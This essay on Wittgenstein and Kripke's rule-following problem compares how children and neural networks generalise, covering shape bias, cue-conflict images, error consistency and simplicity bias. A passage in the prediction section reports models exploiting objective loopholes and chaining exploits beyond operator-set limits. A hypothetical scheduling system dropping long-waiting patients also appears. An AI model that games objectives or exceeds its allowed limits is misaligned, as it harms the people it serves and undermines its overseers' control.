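Kripke takes Wittgenstein's bedrock to be what people are inclined to do, and finds nothing there that could make an inclination right. McDowell takes it to be people already following rules, obeying orders and giving correct answers. On his reading, if we describe only the noises people make in step with one another and the feelings that go with them, we lose sight of the rule and can't reconstruct it from what is left. A child who has been trained into the practice grasps what "+2" requires, and doesn't merely say what others say.

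McDowell can say that someone who means plus should give the sum, without making truth depend on what most people say. But he has trouble explaining why that person will give it. Miller borrows a comparison from Crispin Wright to show why. If a soldier whom everyone calls brave runs away at the first sight of the enemy, with no special excuse, people conclude that he wasn't brave after all. In the same way, if I began confidently answering 5 whenever the numbers got large, people would conclude that I had never meant plus. So what I do later can count against a claim about what I mean now, as it can against a claim about a disposition, and it isn't obvious why this should hold for a basic fact about meaning.

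McDowell would probably say that this demand for an explanation is part of the confusion he is trying to cure. That seems too quick, because we can ask how a child who understands no rules comes to understand one, without insisting that the answer be in terms of noises.

### The child who says 42

Ginsborg's proposal begins with a child who can recite the numerals into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. She gets to 40 and goes on, without hesitating, to 42. Someone asks whether she should have said 43 instead.

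A child who had learned to count by twos through addition problems could defend saying 42 after 40 by replying that she was adding two each time, and that 40 and two make 42. But suppose she learned the way children usually learn to count by ones, by listening to other people, joining in, and responding to encouragement and correction. She may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" or have any idea what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. Ginsborg finds it plausible that she would still be surprised by the suggestion of 43, and would insist that 42 comes next, or belongs there.

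Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity, an "ought" that doesn't depend on a rule the person has already recognized. The child takes 42 to fit what she has said so far, without inferring this from anything. In another example, a child has laid out wooden rods of two, four, six and eight units. The child may be confident that the ten-unit rod goes next, and that a friend reaching for the nine is spoiling the pattern, before grasping that each rod is two units longer than the last. Ginsborg takes the idea from Immanuel Kant's account of beauty, in which someone who finds a thing beautiful thinks that everyone ought to agree, though no rule could prove it.

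To show what the child's attitude adds, Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot. A trainer teaches the parrot to say "green" using objects that all happen to be green, opaque and inedible. When the parrot later sees a translucent green cup or a green apple, it says "green" again. The training didn't determine this, since the examples fitted "green, opaque and inedible" equally well. The parrot went on as it did because parrots innately tend to respond to such training in one way rather than another, which is an inductive bias in the terms used earlier. Ginsborg thinks the same kind of tendency explains why the child says 42, and she says explicitly that the child's sense of fit does *not* explain it. The child's tendencies lead her to 42, which is why 42 seems to her to belong.

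Ginsborg admits that two other descriptions of the child can't be ruled out for certain. The child may be only a more refined parrot, whose apparent sense of fit is pleasure at the thought of an adult's approval. Or she may have already grasped the rule "add two" without being able to put it into words. Ginsborg's main argument against both descriptions, apart from their trouble with Kripke's sceptic, is about learning. If a child had to grasp the concept green before she could sort green things into a box, she couldn't acquire the concept by sorting. But if sorting were only a habit of telling things apart, it is hard to see how getting better at it would bring her closer to the concept. She needs to see the green things as belonging together, which a child might do before she has the concept.

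Kripke assumes that I can be confident of 125 only because I am confident that it agrees with what I meant by "plus". Ginsborg thinks I can take 125 to fit my earlier answers, as the child takes 42 to fit hers, without first settling what I meant. To mean addition by "plus" is then to be disposed to answer with the sum and, each time, to take that answer to fit. Someone who forgets to carry and says 115 hasn't given the answer they are disposed to regard as fitting, and Ginsborg thinks this is enough to make 115 a mistake. Salt can't make a mistake in this sense because it doesn't regard anything as fitting.

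To avoid arguing in a circle, Ginsborg has to distinguish what is fitting from what is correct. The child who says 42 needn't think that another child who says 43 has made an error, because the other child may not be counting by twos and may just be saying a number. We can call 43 a mistake only when we suppose that the other child also has a rule, or would also find 42 fitting.

### Objections to primitive normativity

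Suppose a second child goes on to 43 and is just as sure that it belongs. Ginsborg denies that the two children are on a par, even though neither can cite a rule and siding with the first looks arbitrary. In Ginsborg's view, our intuition that 42 fits and 43 doesn't overrides any theoretical thought that the two are equal. Ginsborg compares this to Bernard Williams's view of ethics, on which I can keep believing that everyone deserves equal consideration even after discovering that other people disagree and that no neutral argument would persuade them.

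Ginsborg makes the same argument about a cleverer child, who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128. The whole sequence consists of the numbers on either side of 3, 7, 31 and 127, the first four Mersenne primes (prime numbers that are one less than a power of two). This child would be some kind of genius, but she would have to explain why 30 comes next, while the child who says 10 would not have to explain her answer.

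This accurately describes our attitude and where our reasons stop. But it doesn't show that our attitude is right, since a community of people who say 43 could say exactly the same about us. Primitive normativity therefore seems to explain how a learner can have a sense of right and wrong continuations before she has any rules better than it explains what makes one continuation right.

In a 2012 reply to Ginsborg, Adrian Haddock questioned whether her proposal escapes the sceptic's regress, and whether it does justice to the thought that what we mean *justifies* what we say. Ginsborg's 2011 paper contains a possible reply to each point. If the child appealed to a rule of doing the same as before, the sceptic could ask whether by "same" she used to mean "quame". But she never gave herself an instruction to go on appropriately, so there is no earlier instruction that could have meant "quappropriately".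 On the second point, Ginsborg thinks the objection to dispositions can be stated without appealing to justification, and she tells readers who disagree to take the result as a sympathetic reconstruction of Kripke.

Claudine Verheggen complained in 2015 that Ginsborg doesn't explain how words come to have conditions of correct use. Developing an idea of Donald Davidson's, Verheggen argues that having such standards requires an awareness that one could be mistaken, which people can get only by talking with someone else about a world they both respond to. It seems that a child alone on an island could meet Ginsborg's conditions but not Verheggen's. Ginsborg would say that a tendency to regard certain answers as fitting already leaves room for error, because one can fail to act on it. For example, I may forget to carry when adding, even if nobody is there to notice. But if the child on the island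 never carries and is content with the results, it is harder for Ginsborg to say that the child is mistaken.

Miller's objections concern the past uses that the new answer is supposed to fit. Ginsborg includes everything a person has heard from parents and teachers, as well as what they have said themselves. Hardly anyone could list the sums they have done in the past day, so it is strange to credit people with knowledge of what fits the whole collection. People also have different histories, so if Smith and Jones have done different sums, we need an explanation of why 125 should fit both histories. And real histories contain mistakes. If a child counted 12, 14, 15, 16 on her way to 40, then 42 doesn't fit everything she has said. Miller argues that discounting the 15 as a slip would rely on what she meant, which is what fitting was supposed to explain.

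The objection about memory is the weakest of the three, because the child's earlier counting could have shaped what now strikes her as fitting even if she doesn't recall it. The other two are serious if primitive normativity is meant to explain what correctness is. But as facts about learners, they are what we would expect if the causal claim were true. People with different and slightly faulty histories do end up agreeing about 42, and a shared inductive bias could explain how. That would explain why they find 42 fitting, but it wouldn't answer Miller's question about which continuation actually fits.

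### Could a network follow a rule?

A neural network trained on number series might write 42 after 40 every time without anything like the child's sense that 42 belongs there. Such a network would be like the parrot in Ginsborg's comparison.

Kripke considered whether a machine could supply the fact that someone means plus. He pointed out that a real calculating machine is finite and can break down, and that we can't tell from its physical workings alone which of its outputs are breakdowns. We also need to know what program its designer had in mind. The point applies even more strongly to a trained network, because nobody wrote down the function it computes. If it answers 5 to 68 + 57, it has done what its weights determine, but the answer is a mistake by the standard of the people who wanted it to add.

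*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) turns this into a general argument about large language models. Producing outputs that match a pattern isn't enough to count as following a rule, because someone who follows a rule belongs to a practice in which others can challenge them, correct them and hold them to what they have said. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks with a language model, all of this happens on the human side. The person decides whether an answer is correct, and people bear the consequences of acting on it. An answer that nobody reads has no standing. The model has nothing at stake and doesn't share the form of life in which its words have their use. Fenoglio thinks a machine is an even stronger case of Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him.

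According to Fenoglio, better performance wouldn't make a model a participant in a practice. Being a participant is a position, like being a party to a contract, and no test of behaviour could show that a system occupies it. The same applies to groups of interacting models. Experimenters have watched conventions emerge in such groups, but Fenoglio counts these as stable patterns that become norms only if people take them up. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

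Fenoglio cites Kripke in support, but Kripke's solution supports that view less clearly. Kripke lets us say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with ours and his errors make sense to us. A network could pass that test, at least for sums. One might reply that the test is meant for people, who already belong to the community in many other ways and whom we can send back to school. But then whether we can say that Jones means addition depends more on his membership in the community, and less on his giving the same answers, than Kripke suggested.

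The rule-following problem also has a practical side, because people give machines instructions. In AI research, "alignment" means getting systems to do what people intend. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling system to shorten the waiting list, and the system removes the patients who have waited longest. The hospital can add exceptions or try to list everything it cares about, but each addition is another interpretation of the original instruction, and the system may follow that in an unwelcome way too. A new clerk wouldn't need such a list, because the clerk grew up among people who keep waiting lists in order to treat the patients on them.

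This suggests training a system more the way Wittgenstein's teacher trains a pupil, by showing it how people carry out instructions in many settings and then approving or rejecting what it does. The examples would have to come from many kinds of people, since clerks in different countries may expect different things. Even this could fail in a situation that is new to everyone, because people may disagree about what would count as following the instruction.

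### Does the difference matter for prediction?

The best reply to Fenoglio is to accept the whole argument and ask what follows for behaviour. To predict whether a network will write 1002 or 1004, it may be enough to know that its continuations match those of people, whether or not it is following a rule. Ginsborg's account supports this reply. On that account, the child says 42 because of a tendency of the kind a parrot could have, not because of her sense of fit, so a network with the same tendencies would say 42 as reliably as she does.

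Fenoglio concedes much of this, accepting that trained systems exploit loopholes in their objectives and behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. The paper compares these failures to metal fatigue in aircraft, which occurs without the aircraft wanting anything. One example is an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face reported in July 2026, in which models pursuing a narrow benchmark objective chained together unforeseen exploits and went beyond the limits their operators had set. Fenoglio denies that the models had adopted a goal of their own, and holds that responsibility stayed with the people who set the objective. That may well be right, and it matters for deciding who should answer for the breach, but it wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the breach.

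A system could also have full standing in some future practice and still have an odd inductive bias, which would lead it to continue our examples in odd ways. Wittgenstein's pupil is a human being who lives among other people and answers to his teacher, yet he writes 1004 after 1000 when told to keep adding 2.

But this reply is limited, because holding oneself to a standard also affects what one does. The child who answers 42 is surprised to be asked about 43, and stands by her answer. Two clerks who get different totals for the same column assume that at least one of them has made a mistake, and add it up again. A network might match people's first answers but still differ from them by giving up 42 as soon as someone questions it, or by leaving two conflicting totals unresolved. A comparison of networks and people therefore has to include how they respond to challenges as well as their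 first answers.

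## Do networks recognize objects by the features people use?

First answers are easiest to compare in vision, because an experimenter can show a person and a network the same picture and ask both what it is. As with number series, familiar examples fit more than one rule. Nearly every cat a child or a network has seen had both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so either feature is enough to tell cats from other things. To find out which one a learner uses, we need an object that has only one of them.

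### How children extend a new name

In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested which features people use to decide what a new word refers to. They showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name such as "dax", and asked which other objects, differing from it in shape, size or texture, had the same name. All three age groups gave shape more weight than size or texture, the adults most of all. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. The young children relied on shape much less when the experimenters asked only which objects went together, without using a new word.

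Children partly learn to extend a new name to objects of the same shape, although doing so looks like a natural reaction. A two-year-old can't give a reason for calling something a dax, and adults depend on this reaction whenever they teach a word by pointing at one example. In an experiment reported in 2002, Smith, Jones and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four invented kinds of object, each with its own shape, over several weeks. Afterwards the children extended other new names by shape too, and outside the laboratory they learned words for objects faster than children who had not had the lessons.

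The bias also varies with the language a child is learning. English grammar separates things one can count from stuff one can't ("a candle", "some wax"), and Japanese grammar mostly doesn't. Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner (1997) found that American and Japanese children both extended the name of a complicated object by shape. For a simple object, such as a cork pyramid, the American children still chose by shape, while the Japanese children chose by shape and by material about equally often. John Lucy found a larger difference among adults. Speakers of Yucatec Maya, a Mexican language in which one counts candles roughly as "long thin wax", tended to match everyday objects by material, while English speakers matched them by shape. Lucy and Suzanne Gaskins found that seven-year-olds in both groups favoured shape, and that the difference appeared only at around nine. People who agree on which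 things are candles can therefore still react differently to a new object when the examples they have seen don't settle how to classify it.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

A network that sorts photographs into fixed classes can't learn "dax" from one example, so researchers usually test networks on familiar objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made what they called cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one object and the texture of another.

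They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car, bottle and oven. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals, these were close-ups of skin or fur, and for bottles, they showed many bottles together. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues next combined objects with textures by style transfer, a technique that can redraw a photograph in the style of Van Gogh. A program adjusts the pixels of a picture until, judging by a network's responses, the picture has the same layout as the object photograph and the same combinations of small patterns as the texture picture, regardless of where those patterns appear. One resulting picture has the outline and face of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. The researchers made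 five pictures for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them there was no right or wrong answer. The four networks classified the same pictures. All were convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and combine the results layer by layer, and all had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. If S is the number of answers that name the shape's category and T the number that name the texture's, the score is

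shape bias = S / (S + T)

Among answers that named the category of either an image's shape or its texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figures for the networks were 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top classification for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

On the original photographs, people and networks had both been right nearly every time. Judged by people's answers, the networks' generalization was deviant on a large scale, although nobody had specified that objects should be classified by shape. Even when Geirhos and colleagues asked ten more people to ignore the shapes and report the textures, these people often reported the shapes.

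### Why the networks went by texture

ImageNet seems to have made texture good enough. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only small patches of a picture, 9 pixels square, and added up the evidence from all of them. No outline fits into a patch of that size. Even so, the right class was among the network's five best guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 93 per cent for a full ResNet-50. (Researchers call a simple feature that happens to suffice in training a shortcut.)

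They then removed the shortcut by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The patch network, trained and tested on these pictures, reached only 10 per cent accuracy. ResNet-50 did much better, and after this training its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 81 per cent instead of 22. The same architecture can evidently favour either texture or shape, depending on its training images.

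Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for these networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, once with shape as the right answer and once with texture. One set showed large letters built from small copies of another letter, like an H made of S's. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

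Hermann and colleagues traced part of the texture bias to a routine step in training. Engineers vary the training photographs by cutting a random piece from each, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of the picture, and enlarging it to full size. A small piece of a cat shows the fur but not the outline. When the researchers cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. In another series, they kept the random crops but added colour distortion, blur and noise, then ruled out crops smaller than 64 per cent of the picture, and finally altered more of the pictures and trained for longer. The shape bias rose with each change, reaching 62.2 per cent. Changing the architecture or training objective had much less effect.

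Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell at the same time, from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found the same pattern across many ImageNet networks: those with higher shape bias tended to have lower ordinary accuracy. ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines, so texture is a sensible feature for a network to use if its only task is to classify ImageNet images. People recognize dogs for other purposes, and rarely need to distinguish breeds as similar as Norfolk and Norwich terriers at a glance.

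### Image generators and blur

Some later models score as high as people on this measure. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported a shape bias of 99 per cent for Google's image generator Imagen, 93 for Stable Diffusion and 92 for Parti, compared with 92 to 99 for individual people. Image generators normally turn descriptions into pictures. To classify a picture with Imagen, one adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the best restoration.

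*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) attributes the generators' shape bias to the loss of fine texture, rather than to their having to draw whole animals when a classifier may need only a patch of skin to tell a cat from an elephant. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes much of the texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues gave slightly blurred pictures to a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, without training it any further. Its shape bias rose from 60 to 96 per cent, the same as people's. Even a standard ResNet-101 reached 80 per cent with a little more blur.

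Blur probably works because it gives the network roughly the same visual information that people had. In a fifth of a second, the eye and the first stages of the visual system pass on little fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the pictures according to measurements of human sensitivity, the network's pattern of errors moved towards people's by about as much as with the best blur. So part of the gap in 2018 came from the network receiving more detail than people did, rather than from a difference in inductive bias.

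The training objective does seem to have an effect of its own. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained a series of networks with the same architecture and data but different mixtures of two goals. The probability that a model assigns to a picture x together with a label y has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part of the training objective rewards the right label, and the second rewards a good model of what pictures look like. The shape bias rose as the researchers gave the second part more weight, reaching nearly 70 per cent in the best mixed networks. Their explanation is that a patch of fur can be enough for the label "cat", but a picture counts as probable only if its parts fit together.

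Ordinary vision networks still tend to recognize objects by texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found this again with a new set of cue-conflict images, and found that guidance from language during training moved the networks markedly towards shape. This at least loosely resembles the children who relied on shape most when they heard a new word. In models that accept text along with a picture, shape bias also depends on the wording of the question, so a single figure can't describe it. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that rewording the prompt shifted such models' answers towards shape or texture, with little effect on accuracy.

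### Training on a child's view of the world

Newborns have blurred vision with faint contrast and little colour, and their sight takes years to mature. A network is normally trained on sharp, full-colour photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether this difference could explain why people and networks differ in shape bias.

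Lu and colleagues combined decades of measurements of human sight from birth to the age of 25 and used them to alter the training pictures. In the main version of the schedule, each pass through the training set stood for two months of life. The program blurred each picture to the sharpness of vision at that age and mixed it with a grey copy, adding more colour as the simulated age rose. To mimic sensitivity to contrast, it broke the picture down into waves of light and dark of different widths and deleted those too faint for a person of that age to detect, so early pictures kept little more than their boldest structure. They tested all the networks on sharp, full-colour pictures.

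A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34 per cent. One version of the schedule raised this to 70 per cent and improved accuracy slightly, from 63 to 65 per cent. A second reached 83 per cent but lost about four points of accuracy. A third, tuned to favour shape, reached 90 per cent, close to the 88 per cent that children of four to six average on the same kind of picture. The bias appeared early, at a stage that corresponds to about 20 months of age.

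Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Immature contrast vision alone produced a shape bias of 73 per cent and blur alone produced 41, compared with 85 for all three together. A network that received the same changes in a shuffled order relied less on shape. These results make it plausible that early visual experience contributes to people's reactions, but results from networks can't show that infants acquire the shape bias this way.

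Their most telling result comes from a different test, which uses pictures of scenes whose elements form a large, simple shape. People spot these shapes easily. The standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 9 per cent of the time, and the network trained to favour shape did so 36 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, large commercial models of the time, scored 15 and 21 per cent even though the prompt told them to look for a shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, the method that had produced such a high shape bias in 2018, scored only 14 per cent. It had evidently learned something that works on cue-conflict images without learning to recognize shapes in general, so a network can do well on those images without generalizing as people do.

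### Children and a network in the same lesson

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, also used invented names. They taught six categories, with names like "modi" and "zorg", to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small convolutional network. A category could depend on an object's shape, its size or the pattern on its surface. To learn what a modi was, the children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each, and the experimenter said which objects were modis in one, three or all six of the pairs. The children then had to find the six modis among twelve new objects. The network learned from the same sort of pairs, and Qiu and Leong trained it 20 times from different random starts.

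With one labelled pair, and with pairs that made the relevant feature easy to pick out, the scores were as follows.

| What defined the category | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% |
| Size | 69% | 91% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent. With all six pairs labelled, the network's score for shape rose to 80 per cent. When other features varied in distracting ways, the children remained good at shape but fell to between 48 and 62 per cent on size, a feature on which the network made no mistakes. The children and the network differed in more than skill, because the feature that was easiest for one was hardest for the other.

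The exact figures warrant caution. The children's score was the share of the six modis they picked out, which doesn't penalize a child who says yes to everything, while the network's score covered all the objects. Qiu and Leong also couldn't match the children's and the network's experience before the lesson, and the children had already spent years naming cups and shoes, mostly by shape.

### Do cue-conflict images measure what they seem to?

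In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) rejected the claim that started this research and found several faults in the cue-conflict test. The texture pictures also contain colours and bits of outline, so an answer that matches the "texture" may be based on those instead. The texture also fills the background of the cue-conflict images, which adds evidence for the texture's category. People answered by clicking on small silhouette icons, which could have biased them towards shape.

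Burgert and colleagues also argued that a conflict between two cues shows which one an observer follows, but that the observer may still recognize objects well without that cue. To measure how much each observer needed each cue, they removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and recorded how much accuracy the observer kept. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written names.

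They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They disturbed the overall shape by cutting the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a six-by-six grid to break up the parts as well. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent with nine shuffled pieces. With 36 pieces it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

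This is evidence against the idea that the network mainly needs texture, because the small pieces still contain all the texture and the network failed on them. But it didn't need the whole outline either, or it would have done worse with nine pieces. It seems to have relied on medium-sized parts, such as an ear or a wheel. (Shuffling also creates unnatural straight edges where the pieces meet, which may explain some of the loss.) Newer training methods made a large difference here too. An improved ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent, and the more recent ConvNeXt V2 kept 65. Later researchers have distinguished between the features a network prefers and those it needs. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which brought a network's choices on cue-conflict images close to people's, describes this only as a change of preference, not as a reduced reliance on texture.

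Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, questioned the human side of the comparison. They asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images and measured agreement among their answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. On a new set of images, which they built from categories with an unmistakable shape (such as an hourglass) or an unmistakable texture (such as a strawberry), agreement was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

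People often can't tell what the texture in a cue-conflict image is supposed to be, and someone who can't identify the texture can hardly choose it over the shape. This may be another reason why the observers in 2018 kept reporting shapes after being told to report textures, and it probably accounts for some of the 95.9 per cent as well.

Kim and colleagues also object to the score. A model that names the shape in 80 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 20 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent, but so does a model that names the shape in 8 per cent and the texture in 2 per cent, even though it gets nearly everything wrong. The score can also rise just because a model gets worse at recognizing textures. These problems could arise in practice, since ImageNet networks choosing freely among all their classes named the shape in about 4 per cent of the cue-conflict images and the texture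 in about 21 per cent.

A weaker form of the original finding still holds, though the description "people use shape and networks use texture" was too simple. People and the networks of 2018 responded very differently to the same pictures. The children in Qiu and Leong's lesson differed from their network in the same direction, without any style transfer.

### Sharing mistakes

We can also compare two observers' reactions without deciding in advance which features matter, by checking whether they get the same pictures wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure of this in *Beyond accuracy*. They called it error consistency and based it on a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

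Suppose two observers classify the same pictures, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. Even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, they will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. They therefore agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, where "agree" means that both are right or both are wrong. In general, for observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

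c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa compares this with the agreement actually observed:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If our two observers agree on 91 per cent of the pictures, κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With 200 pictures, each observer makes 20 mistakes. They would share about 2 of these by chance, but they share 11 when κ is 0.5.

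A 2020 study compared how sixteen convolutional networks and the people from the earlier experiments classified the same silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images. People agreed well beyond chance about which pictures were hard, and the networks' errors overlapped even more, despite their different designs. But between people and networks, kappa was close to zero on the line drawings and cue-conflict images, so knowing which of these a person got wrong barely helped predict a network's mistakes.

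The figures have risen since. Wolff and colleagues give these averages over 17 sets of pictures, most of them distorted in some way:

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a Google model with 22 billion weights | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP with blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

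Imagen has almost the same accuracy as people and a slightly higher shape bias, but it shares noticeably fewer of their errors than they share with each other. CLIP has a much lower shape bias than ViT-22B, yet it agrees with people slightly more. Accuracy measures how many pictures an observer gets right, and shape bias measures how often the observer follows one cue over another, so two observers can match on both and still get different pictures wrong. The blurred CLIP matches people exactly on both, but it still shares slightly fewer of their errors than they share with each other.

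Other estimates are similar. Chang Ortega and colleagues put the agreement between people at about 0.39, and *LAION-C* (2025), which used a newer set of heavily distorted pictures, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of models. Small differences shouldn't count for much because estimates of kappa are noisy, which is the subject of *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025).

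Kappa measures only whether answers are right or wrong, so a person who takes a blurred cat for a dog and a network that takes it for an oven count as agreeing, even though their reactions differ. Kappa also can't be high for an observer who is much more accurate than people. A network that never made a mistake would have a kappa of zero with everybody, since it would have no errors to share. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also warns that accuracy and consistency may be hard to separate in practice. A low kappa can therefore come from a lack of the usual human mistakes as well as from strange ones, and only the strange mistakes are deviant generalization.

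The most recent comparison, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), tested 45 models, including several large commercial ones, on 80 of the silhouettes from 2018 and compared their errors with those of the original ten observers. People were right 72 per cent of the time, and their average kappa with one another was 0.49. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of these matched people's errors as closely as people matched one another's: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59), GPT-5.4 (0.54), GPT-5.5 (0.51) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.49). Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.44 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.39.

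These numbers are rough because there were only 80 pictures. Agreement between people also varies, with kappa ranging from 0.15 to 0.81 across pairs of observers. Still, the best models now make mistakes on silhouettes much as a typical person does, which no network did in 2020. The match doesn't steadily improve as models do. Claude Opus 4.7, the direct successor to the top model, was more accurate (81 per cent against 78) but had a kappa of only 0.33.

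A model's resemblance to people on one task also does not carry over to another. Athreya and Malladi showed the models three photographs of objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The only correct answer is the one most people choose, so the task comes close to testing what Cavell called a sense of what is similar to what. When researchers put the same triplets to people again, the majority choice was the same 86 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 matched the majority more often than any other model, in 56 per cent of 500 triplets. Claude Opus 4.6, whose errors on silhouettes were the most human, matched it in 40 per cent, and always picking the photograph in the same position would have matched it in 39 per cent.

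## Do networks and people prefer the same simple rules?

A shared preference for simple rules, like a shared sense of similarity, could lead people and networks to continue examples in the same way. If asked why nobody answers 5 to 68 + 57, most people would probably say that plus is simpler than quus, Kripke's function that matches plus for small numbers but gives 5 for larger ones. Whether this explains anything depends on what "simple" means and whether the same rules are simple for a network.

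### How long is a rule?

The usual way to make "simple" exact is to measure the length of a description. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the same idea in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it:

C_U(x) = min { l(q) : U(q) = x }

Here x is the string, U is the computer or programming language, q is a program, and l(q) is the program's length in bits. A string of a million digits that just repeats 01 has a very short program. But most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but only 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 programs at least two digits shorter, so fewer than half of the strings can have such a program.

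Functions have description lengths too. In an ordinary programming language, plus is "return x + y", and quus is "if x < 57 and y < 57, return x + y; otherwise return 5". The description of quus contains the description of plus and adds a condition and a second answer. The deviant pupil's rule for "+2" is likewise longer than the teacher's, because it has to include 1000 and what changes there. A learner who always chose the shortest rule that fits the examples would therefore say 125 and write 1002. Such a learner has a simplicity bias, an inductive bias toward functions with short descriptions.

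No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so researchers use stand-ins, such as how much a standard compression method shrinks the string, or the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses the function.

### Simple in which language?

How short a description is depends on the language it is written in. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to raise this kind of problem. A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the emeralds they first examine after t to be green.

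Grue looks more complicated than green because its definition mentions a time, but this depends on which colour words are basic. Suppose "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", applying to blue things examined before t and to green things otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define our word "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of green would mention a time.

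We can do the same to plus. Let "mus" be a companion to quus:

x mus y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57

x mus y = x + y, otherwise

If someone's only basic words for combining numbers were "quus" and "mus", they would need a longer description for plus than for quus. They would define x plus y as x quus y when both numbers are less than 57, and as x mus y otherwise.

Mathematicians have a partial answer, the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V,

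|C_U(x) − C_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two languages but not on the string x. The theorem holds because one can always write a translator from V in U, so the shortest description in U is never longer than the shortest one in V plus the translator. For a string of a billion digits, a translator of a few thousand hardly matters. But plus and quus differ by only a few dozen characters, and a translator could easily be longer than that. The theorem therefore doesn't settle which of them is simpler. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, observe that a suitable choice of machine makes any string as simple as one likes.

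Kripke rejected simplicity as an answer to the sceptic for a different reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among ten candidates for the fact that makes it true that someone meant plus. Kripke argued that simplicity only helps us choose between hypotheses about something we can't observe directly. Physicists may use it to decide what to believe about electrons, but a being who could see electrons wouldn't need it. The sceptic can agree that plus is the better guess and still deny that any fact could make it right.

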